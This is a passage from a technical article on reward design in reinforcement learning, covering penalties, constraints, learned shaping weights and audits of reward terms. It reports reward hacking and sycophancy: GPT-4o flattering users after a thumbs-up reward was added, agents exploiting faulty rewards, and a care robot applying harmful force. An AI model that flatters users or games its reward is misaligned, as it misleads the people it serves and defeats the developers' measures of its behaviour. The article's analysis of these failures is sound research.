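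Ramirez and colleagues also argue that weights are hard to tune. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, and 15 of the runs reached the target. The learned multiplier gave an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a good weight. But each attempt takes a full training run, whereas updating a multiplier made runs only about 2 to 5 per cent longer.

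Finally, they argue that a stated limit improves accountability because it makes an accidental change easier to recognise. Lowering the weight on unsafe responses looks like routine tuning, although the model may then produce more of them. If a developer instead raises a stated limit from 1 to 2 per cent, the requirement has visibly been relaxed, and anyone can check whether the model meets it.

This argument is strongest when the limit applies to a quantity with clear units, such as torque or the number of collisions. A learned cost model's score has no such units, so a limit on it may be as arbitrary as a weight. Safe RLHF uses labels to place the boundary between safe and harmful at zero, but the designer must still choose a margin.

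The case for a fixed penalty is strongest when each unit of harm offsets a fixed amount of reward. Suppose each unit of cost in the two-action example does damage worth 0.5 units of reward. Always playing A is then worth 0.5, while playing A only as often as the limit of 0.3 allows is worth 0.15. If the damage is worth 2 instead, the best policy is never to play A, and playing it up to the limit loses 0.3. A penalty equal to the damage gives the best policy in both cases, which the limit does in neither.

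A fixed penalty is also simpler, because the objective stays the same throughout training and there is no oscillating multiplier. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed some algorithms designed for constrained problems. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. They also accept that a constraint met in training may fail on new data, but penalties have the same weakness.

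A designer can combine a fixed penalty with a limit. The fixed penalty discourages harm even when the agent is well below the limit, and a multiplier increases the penalty only when the total safety cost would otherwise exceed the limit.

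## Learned weights as a middle path

With a learned multiplier, the designer doesn't have to set the weight on a safety cost, but still has to set a limit on that cost. Many auxiliary terms have neither a natural limit nor a known correct weight. Even then, the designer may be able to score the finished agent and choose the weight that produces the highest score. This score is the outer objective. The auxiliary term is part of the training reward but not of the outer objective. It can change which policy is best under the training reward, as long as the resulting agent does better on the outer objective.

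### The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads a particular agent to the highest score on the designer's own measure. Sorg and colleagues tested how much a separate training reward can help. In one experiment, a simulated bird searches for worms on a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten. The bird sees a worm only when both are on the same square. It plans far ahead, but its model of the world does not record which corridors it has already checked.

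The experimenters searched over training rewards of the form

w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. The second part rewards actions that it has not tried recently. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
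|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Best training reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

An agent whose reward was exactly the designer's objective ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. This was probably because it kept returning to the square where it had once found a worm. Its model gave that square some chance of holding food, but the next worm always appeared elsewhere. A novelty bonus sent the agent into the other corridors.

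The best training reward would be absurd as a statement of what the designer wants. The bird earns 0.89 for taking an action it has not taken for ten steps, six times as much as it earns for a worm. The reward works only because of how this particular bird learns and plans.

### Why the benefit disappears

In a second experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With a limit of zero, the bird ignored all rewards and moved at random, so no training reward could help. With a limit of one to seven steps, the best training reward could help a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. With a limit of eight or more, the bird could plan a route to the worm from any square, and the designer's reward was already the best.

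This fits their conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward, since no policy can beat the best one under the designer's own reward. A designer who later gives the agent more memory or a better algorithm should therefore retune the weight of any learning aid.

### Learning a weight by gradient

Sorg and colleagues searched for weights by simulating an agent with each candidate reward. That is practical for two weights on a small grid. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, learn a weight for every state and action while a single agent trains. The training reward is

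r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the base reward, f is an auxiliary term that the designer supplies, and z is the learned weight. The inner problem is to find the policy that maximises this sum. The outer problem is to find the weights whose resulting policy earns the most base reward. Researchers call such a nested pair of problems bi-level optimisation.

The weight z is difficult to learn because it doesn't appear in the outer score and affects that score only by changing the policy. The method therefore has to compute how a different weight would have changed the last policy update.

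Suppose an agent chooses between action A, with a base reward of 1, and action B, with a base reward of 0. A badly chosen auxiliary term pays 1 for B, with weight z. The policy has one parameter θ, and the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Training starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, and each inner update moves θ by the gradient of the training reward:

θ′ = θ + p(1 − p)(1 − z)

With z = 1, the two actions tie and θ stays at 0. With z = 1.1, the same update would have lowered θ by 0.025 and the probability of A to about 0.494. The chain rule gives the general result:

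change in base reward per unit of z = (change per unit of θ′) × (change in θ′ per unit of z) = 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625

The outer update therefore lowers z, and the next inner update uses the new weight. The sign stays negative for every value of z, so the weight keeps falling past zero, where the bonus for B becomes a penalty. If the term had rewarded A instead, the same calculation would have raised the weight.

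Hu and colleagues' simplest gradient method treats the earlier policy as fixed, as this example does. A more exact version also tracks how all previous weights affected the current policy, which takes more computation. Their other approach gives the weights to the policy as an input, so the program can directly calculate how the policy responds to them.

### Helpful and harmful terms

Hu and colleagues tested these methods on the task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. The base reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful auxiliary term added 0.1 to the reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In the version with two possible pushes, a standard algorithm reached about 170 steps without the term and nearly 200 with it. In the version with pushes of any strength, one method raised the term's average weight from 1 to about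 1.5, and another raised it to about 1.8.

They then replaced the bonus with a harmful term, a penalty of 0.1 whenever the pole's lean decreased. Agents that received this penalty at full weight performed badly throughout training. When agents could push with any strength, those with learned weights reached about 130 steps under one method and about 180 under the other two. The weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus, as in the two-action example. New agents that started with these weights learned faster than agents in the first run and ended up performing better than agents trained without any auxiliary term.

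A separate weight for every state is not always worthwhile. When the term helped everywhere or hurt everywhere, a single learned weight worked faster than any of the three methods. But it did worse than those methods when the term helped while the pole leaned right and hurt while it leaned left.

### Learning the reward function

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, also learn both a weight on the base reward and an extra reward. They replace the one-update calculation with the condition that the inner gradient is zero at the final policy, once training has finished. If the weights change slightly, the policy must change enough to bring the gradient back to zero.

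In the two-action example, an entropy bonus of weight 1 makes the final policy satisfy

log[p / (1 − p)] = 1 − z

Differentiating both sides shows that p changes by −p(1 − p) per unit of z, which is −0.25 at z = 1. The calculation doesn't require a record of how training reached that policy, but the final policy must respond smoothly to the weight. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy jumps from A to B as z passes 1, and the derivative is zero everywhere else, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the weight.

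Gupta and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives, adding the auxiliary term at full strength and adding a potential-based version of it. The table gives scores on two tasks. The maximum score on the pole task is 500. In the other task, an underpowered car must climb a hill, and the best scores are close to 1.

| Task and auxiliary term | Learned reward | Term at full strength | Potential-based version |
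|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, bonus for a good policy's actions | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Pole, bonus for a bad policy's actions | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Car, bonus for a good policy's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Car, bonus for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The learned reward was the only one that did well in every row. When the bonus was good, the learned reward did no better than simply adding the bonus, so it is best understood as protection against a bad bonus.

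The potential-based column is not a fair test of the 1999 theorem, because the potential depended on the action and the agents did not add it back before comparing actions. The leftover term penalised whichever action the bonus was meant to encourage, which explains why this version failed with good advice on the pole task and succeeded with bad advice.

In one grid, agents received a bonus of 50 for entering the central square and a reward of 100 at the goal. The full bonus encouraged them to circle around the centre. The learned weight turned the bonus into a penalty, and the agents went to the goal.

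*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses a neural network, rather than a term from the designer, to produce an additional reward for each situation and action. The policy trains on the sum of this reward and the game score, while the network trains on the game score alone, again by computing gradients through one policy update.

This improved the average result on all 15 Atari video games tested, by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. But Zheng and colleagues chose the best settings for each game, including the overall weight of the learned reward, which they still set by hand. They used the same settings for all five simulated robots and delivered the task reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved results on four robots and worsened results on the fifth.

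They also trained with the learned reward alone, and on three of the five robots this worked about as well as using both rewards. The network had therefore learned enough from the task score to produce a reward that could train the whole behaviour, which is far more than adjusting the strength of a bonus.

### Keeping a bonus without its distortion

These ideas suit exploration bonuses, which help at first but can later distract the agent. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) add a constraint that the policy should give up no task reward for the bonus. The bonus's weight rises when the agent needs to explore and falls when it doesn't. If the constraint held exactly, the bonus could only affect the choice among policies that are equally good at the task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving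 Reward Shaping*, point out that the method is not guaranteed to leave the optimum unchanged and needs additional neural networks.

Fading a term out is simpler. In PIES, the method that Behboudian and colleagues prefer for taking advice, the influence of the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. Once it reaches zero, the agent follows its own estimates, so bad advice cannot change the policy it settles on. The designer still has to choose C. On a small grid, the best of four values was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Choosing C therefore also needs an outer objective, in this case how quickly the agent learned.

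Fading also assumes that the agent will eventually perform well without the auxiliary reward. Forbes and colleagues tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. They faded the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

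A method that subtracted the whole bonus at the end of each episode never scored. The amount subtracted has to be scaled up to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a final subtraction about 23,000 times as large.

Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus throughout training and adjusts it only where the bonus would reverse a choice. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse in total. If the action is at least as good on task reward, ADOPS raises the bonus as needed to make the action at least as good in total.

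For example, suppose the current policy has an expected task reward of 10 and expected bonuses of 2. An action would lead to a task reward of 9.5, an immediate bonus of 2 and later bonuses worth 1.5. Its total of 13 exceeds the policy's 12, so the method cuts the immediate bonus to just under 1. If the immediate bonus were 0.8, the total would be 11.8 and the method would leave the bonus unchanged.

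They proved that this preserves the optimal policies if the estimates are exact and training never settles on a policy that could be strictly improved by changing one action. Estimates are poor early in training, so another version phases in the correction. Over 20 runs each, every version had a higher average score than the unmodified bonus, but only the phased-in version's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

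Fading and this correction both restore the policy that the base reward favours, even where that reward is mistaken, so neither suits a term that is supposed to change the optimum. In a 2026 review, Bahrpeyma counted 21 entries for methods that add an adaptive term to the reward. None of them both chose the term by its measured effect on performance and guaranteed an unchanged optimum. A method could in principle do both by learning a potential function, because potential-based terms leave the optimum unchanged.

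### What the outer objective has to measure

Hu, Gupta, Zheng and their colleagues all use the base reward as the outer objective. That is reasonable for a learning aid, which is meant to raise the base reward, but it fails for a term that adds a preference that the base reward omits or protects against errors in that reward.

The failure occurs because raising a penalty's weight can never raise the base reward of the best policy. If the learner can find the best policy, a weight of zero therefore always gives the highest outer score. A learner that can't find it may keep some weight, but only as much as helps it earn the faulty reward.

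In the three-answer example of a KL penalty, the answers have base rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that the third answer gets its reward of 2 only because of an error in the reward and is really worth 0, while the other two rewards are correct.

| Weight β | Average base reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reference | 0.40 | 0.20 |
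| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

An outer objective based on the base reward yields β = 0, and the policy then gives only the worthless answer. Basing the objective on true quality yields β ≈ 1.03 instead. Both scores are higher with some training than with none, so a designer who watched only the base reward would see no sign of the problem.

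One of Hu and colleagues' experiments shows the same process with a safety term. They took the limit on motor torque from Tessler and colleagues' work on constrained robots and turned it into an auxiliary reward for low torque. The outer objective was each simulator's standard task reward. The learned weights slowed the decline in torque on two robots and made torque rise on two others. Hu and colleagues say that the term came from safety research and that they cared only about the task reward. The method worked by that standard, but a designer who had added the term to protect the motors would have lost that protection.

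This problem affects language rewards just as much. Tuning the weight of the language-consistency reward in *Think Natively* for accuracy would have pushed the model towards answering every question in English.

The outer objective therefore has to measure what the base reward leaves out or gets wrong. It could use careful human review of a sample of answers, measurements of the actual harm, or tests that the policy never trains on. These are better candidates than a second reward model trained on new human comparisons of the same kind, which may overrate the same answers, in which case its scores would add little.

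Even if such a score exists, there are two reasons not to train the policy on it directly. People can review a few thousand answers but not the millions that training may produce, and the policy would begin to exploit the score's errors. Using the score only to choose one of 24 weights passes less than 5 bits of information from it to the policy (log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6), which leaves little room to exploit those errors. That protection is much weaker when a reward network learns from the score at every update. Zheng and colleagues' robots learned whole behaviours from such a network, so it could also lead a policy to exploit the score.

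### Language models

Some work on language models already uses people's judgements as the outer objective. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write positive tweets. The inner problem trains the language model on a reward model's scores. The outer problem adjusts the reward model to agree with human choices between pairs of texts, accounting for how each adjustment will change the language model. The usual procedure, which trains the reward model once and then freezes it, did substantially worse in this experiment.

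The experiment tests learning the whole reward, so it does not show how well the approach would set the weight of a single term, such as a KL penalty. The approach is also limited by the human choices it learns from. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, both levels will push the model towards confidence.

*MetaOPD* (2026) applies the one-update calculation to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions on text the student has written. A small network sets how much each token counts. For every batch, the program makes a trial update of the student, uses the result to improve the weighting network, discards the trial student and then makes the real update with the new weights. The weights apply to parts of a training loss rather than to terms of a reward, but the structure is the same. *MetaOPD* shows that this kind of calculation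 is feasible in language-model training.

### Cost, short horizons and overfitting

Trying each weight in a separate run is the simplest method, but it uses the most compute because every candidate needs a full training run. The gradient methods learn the weights within one run but have to differentiate through the learning process. If they do this by storing every inner update, memory use grows with the number of updates. Gupta and colleagues' method avoids this, and its time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters, but it relies on the inner training having nearly reached its final policy.

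Looking only one update ahead takes less compute but biases the choice towards terms that help immediately. It would have missed the benefit of rewarding Singh and colleagues' agent for opening empty boxes, because that practice helped only when the food arrived much later. Gupta and colleagues note more generally that one or a few inner steps cannot fully show where training will lead. The bias is most serious for exploration bonuses, which usually lower task reward before they raise it.

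The outer score is also noisy. Suppose a designer tries 24 weights, has people review 400 answers for each, and every weight really produces 50 per cent good answers. Each result has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the best of the 24 will on average appear about 5 points better than it is. Zheng and colleagues searched over up to 24 combinations of settings for each Atari game, with five runs per agent, and reported the best, so some of their improvement may come from selecting the highest of several noisy scores. Bahrpeyma notes that differences between random seeds also make training runs hard to compare. A designer can correct for this by scoring the chosen weight again on new answers and new runs.

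A weight can also fit the training environment too closely. Sorg and colleagues checked this with two further grids, one with a dark room where the bird could not tell its location and one with a fan that blew it away from the worm. The training reward combined food, a penalty for places where the bird's predictions were poor, and a bonus for rarely tried actions. In the fan grid, the best weights for that grid earned 0.0806 worms per step, those from the dark-room grid earned 0.0782, and the designer's own reward earned 0.0335. Weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 earned 0.0801. The exact values hardly mattered here, but the reward had only three weights and the two worlds were similar. A network that assigns a reward to every situation has many more ways to fit one environment, and needs testing in others before a designer relies on it.

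## Finding changes nobody intended

An accidental change is easy to miss when every score the developers watch is rising. OpenAI has described two such changes that reached ChatGPT users. In both cases, a reward that OpenAI added for a good reason also made the model do something nobody wanted.

### A reward for playful language

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for that style, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reward also encouraged mentions of goblins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI measured how often it used certain phrases. A safety researcher who had noticed a few odd mentions of creatures asked colleagues to measure those words too. "Goblin"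 had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful explains part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. If the words had made no difference to the score, we would expect about half.

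The change was meant to provide a playful style for users who chose it, but it also accidentally tended to give the highest scores to playful answers that included a goblin.

The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI applied the reward only when the instruction was present, but as creature words such as "goblin" became more common with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The reward had not changed which answers were best without the instruction, so calculating the optimal policy would not have predicted this spread.

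Fine-tuning then reinforced the habit. Developers often train a model to imitate answers that an earlier model wrote. Some of these answers contained creature words, so the next model used them more often, including in answers available for later training. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how fast such a loop can grow. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 1,000 and raises the reward by 0.05 on average, and β is also 0.05. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the word by e, or about 2.7. If the developers use the resulting model as the reference for the next round and the reward for the word stays the same, the odds grow by the same factor again. After three rounds, the word appears in about 2 per cent of answers.

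OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

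The comparison that identified the reward used only answers and scores from training, so OpenAI could have made it much earlier if it had known which words to look for. A list of the words whose frequency rose most during training, compiled separately for answers without the Nerdy instruction, could have identified those words and shown that they had spread to answers without the instruction.

### A reward for users' approval

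On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

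The new reward was meant to reduce answers that users would give a thumbs-down, which usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes also favour answers that agree with them, and the extra flattery was accidental. OpenAI's first explanation, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone can cause a problem together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and three new rewards each score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. The candid answer still scores higher overall with one or two of them added, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. The changes to GPT-4o were not all rewards, but their effects could have added up in a similar way.

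OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. But the measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the model, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well on them. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

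A more direct test would have been to write pairs of answers, one candid and one flattering, and score them with the full weighted sum of rewards. OpenAI has since begun adding tests for flattery to its launch process and has committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

### Writing down what a term is for

A designer can start by recording, for each term, which behaviour it should change, which behaviour it should leave alone and how much it may reduce the base reward. For the Nerdy reward, the designer might have written "more playful with the Nerdy instruction, no change without it", and could then test the second half of that prediction by counting words in responses produced without the instruction.

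Few researchers keep such records, judging by the ten publications on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues examined closely in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Eight of the ten included rewards for how to drive as well as for the results of driving, and none of those eight explained which parts expressed the true objective and which were there only to help the agent learn. Only one of the ten fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending a run and the length of a time step, all of which can affect the best policy. The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had all adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

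Knox and colleagues recommend defining any learning aid separately from the true reward and reporting the totals for both. A written list of reward terms also makes omissions and double counting easier to spot. For example, a reward for progress that leaves out passenger comfort doesn't penalize violent braking, while separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count damage to the car twice. The list can't reveal an effect that nobody thought of, such as goblins.

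### Solving small cases exactly

If the task has a small version, a designer can compute the best policy without training an agent. Value iteration, the usual method, recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing. Because no learning is involved, a bad policy means the reward is wrong.

Booth and colleagues used this method to check the rewards that 30 experts had written for the grid with food and water. 25 of the rewards led to the right policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One expert's reward gave 0.5 for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The best policy under this reward was to go and eat when the food was in an adjacent corner, but to stay at the water and remain hungry when the food was in the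 opposite corner. A designer who computed the best policy only for adjacent corners would have approved this reward.

The experts' comments suggest why such errors were common. Eighty-three per cent of the experts set rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, which determines the best policy.

Exact solutions are impractical for most real tasks, though a few representative answers can stand in for everything a language model might write. Exact solutions also apply only to the reward as written, so they don't reveal a mistake in the training program, such as a biased gradient for a KL penalty, or a behavior that spreads beyond the setting where it earns reward.

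### Trade-offs that somebody has to endorse

The weights in a reward imply exchange rates, which a designer can calculate and show to other people. Knox and colleagues did this for nine driving rewards, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total. This can happen when the reward for covering half the route exceeds the penalty for the collision.

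They then asked how risky driving could be before staying parked became the better choice. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. The two choices are equally good when

p × total for success + (1 − p) × total for a crash = total for staying parked

Suppose the reward is 10 for a successful trip, −90 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success is p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, the car then covers 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 kilometres per collision. Any policy safer than that scores better than staying parked. To require a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to set the crash reward to about −1,000,000.

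Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a driving policy would have been acceptable if it crashed at 2,000 times the rate roughly estimated for legally drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. The same kind of calculation shows that the length reward in Metis-1.6 made long reasoning worthwhile only if it more than doubled the chance of a correct answer.

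One defence of a low collision penalty is that a high one would teach a car that is still learning to drive never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can use a low penalty as a temporary learning aid and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They add that learning aids imply trade-offs of their own. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications in their full review rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

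These calculations take little work, but they cover only the situations that somebody thinks to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in something as complex as traffic. It suggests programs that generate critical driving scenarios as a possible first step towards automating the check.

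### Training with and without a term

The most common empirical check is ablation, which means retraining without the term and comparing the results. It can confirm an intended change. *Don't Click That* (2026) describes a system that helps web agents resist deceptive interfaces, with a reward that penalises errors by severity. Removing the severity weighting raised the fatal error rate from 9.75 to 27.53 per cent. Another version, which based the reward purely on confidence, had a comparable pass rate but a fatal error rate of 12.37 per cent, so comparing pass rates alone would not have revealed the difference.

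A term's apparent value can also depend on the benchmark. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with five terms in its reward, and removed each term in turn. Without the term that scored the arguments the model passed to a tool, the model's result fell by 4.2 percentage points on one benchmark but rose on another, because the model called tools more aggressively. Whether the term is worth keeping depends on which benchmark is closer to the designer's objective.

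The measure used to find unintended changes should not include the auxiliary term. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to find cases where AI agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. It counts the findings with fixed rules that share no parameters with the reward, so changing a weight can change what the model learns but not how the rules count it. The main version found violations of 10 of the 20 policies. The form of the reward mattered much more than the exact value of the weight tested. Varying that weight fourfold changed the count by at most one policy, but replacing the credit for each separate policy with a general reward for diversity cut coverage to 35 per cent.

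A separate measure can also expose harm that people watching the agent would miss. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which language models write rewards for simulated robots and revise them based on the results. One robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but poorly on a separate score for what patients prefer. At one point it had pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged whether the robot had done its task. Their judgements correlated only weakly with the benchmark on these care tasks (0.36), compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as opening a drawer.

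In the same study, 9 of 67 policies for a humanoid robot earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether training was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. A designer can therefore show that a reward is faulty without a training run, by writing a bad policy that scores well.

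An ablation compares the policies two agents learned, which may not be the optimal policies for their rewards. On one of the rewards that Booth and colleagues tested, one learning algorithm had an average total score of 232,055 and another had 107. To distinguish a change in the optimal policy from a failure in training, a designer can score both agents on the full reward, which includes the term, and on the base reward, which doesn't. If the agent trained with the term does better than the other on the full reward but worse on the base reward, the term has probably changed the optimal policy. If it does worse on both, training failed to find a better policy that was available.

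Booth and colleagues also warn that designers often tune a reward to suit one version of a learning algorithm, so removing part of the algorithm can make results worse even if that part wasn't helping. The same problem can arise when removing a reward term, because the other weights may suit a reward that includes it. A fair comparison retunes those weights after removing the term.

All of this takes a lot of compute. In the ablations reported in *What Broke & Why*, one run without a reward component ran out of memory at step 618, the developers had paused another, and a third had yet to start. Removing terms one at a time also misses combinations like the one that affected GPT-4o. Testing every combination takes 8 runs for three terms and 32 for five, not counting repeats with other weights or random seeds. Even then, a small model may look safe because it can't find a harmful policy that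 a more capable model would.

### Replacing a learning aid

If a term is meant only to help the agent learn, the designer can replace it with a potential-based version and train again. The replacement cannot change the optimal policy if its potential is zero wherever a run ends. If the agent then settles on different behaviour, a likely explanation is that the original term changed the optimal policy, though one of the two versions may have been harder to learn from.

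A test that needs no training can show that some terms are not potential-based. Without discounting, the bonuses from a potential-based term always sum to zero along a path that returns to its starting point. The bonus of 0.3 for entering B sums to 0.3 on every trip from A to B and back, so no potential could produce it. Neither version of the check is useful for a term that expresses a preference, because making such a term potential-based would remove the change the designer wants.

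### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading, because doubling every reward alters all the numbers and leaves the optimum alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores harmless differences. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

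where the average is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average contains the same quantity with the opposite sign, so the shaping cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposites.

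In one example, two rewards on a grid have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy under one of them takes a longer route to avoid a cliff. Training on the grid without slipping would have made the two rewards look equivalent.

The sample of moves has to include the places where the rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 on moves from an agent acting at random and 0.00005 on moves from an expert. It rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two, because the mixture included the remote spot more often. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained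 on the true reward.

EPIC does not use the rules by which the environment moves from state to state. It can therefore cover environments that the agent has not yet met, but it may count differences on moves that can never happen. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that do take these rules into account. One of them replaces the reward for each action with

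average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

where V is the expected future reward from a state under some fixed policy. It then rescales the results to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also sets upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

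Estimates are less reliable in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the other rewards sensibly, with the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.71. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) objects that calculating V can take about as much work as finding a policy, the step the distance was supposed to avoid.

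A small distance does not guarantee that training will produce a good agent either. Gleave and colleagues found that rewards closer to the true one produced better agents in a maze. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward had almost no correlation with an agent's rank on the benchmark (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). Neither distance can handle a full KL penalty, because both compare fixed rewards and part of the penalty changes with the policy.

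### Auditing what a term favours

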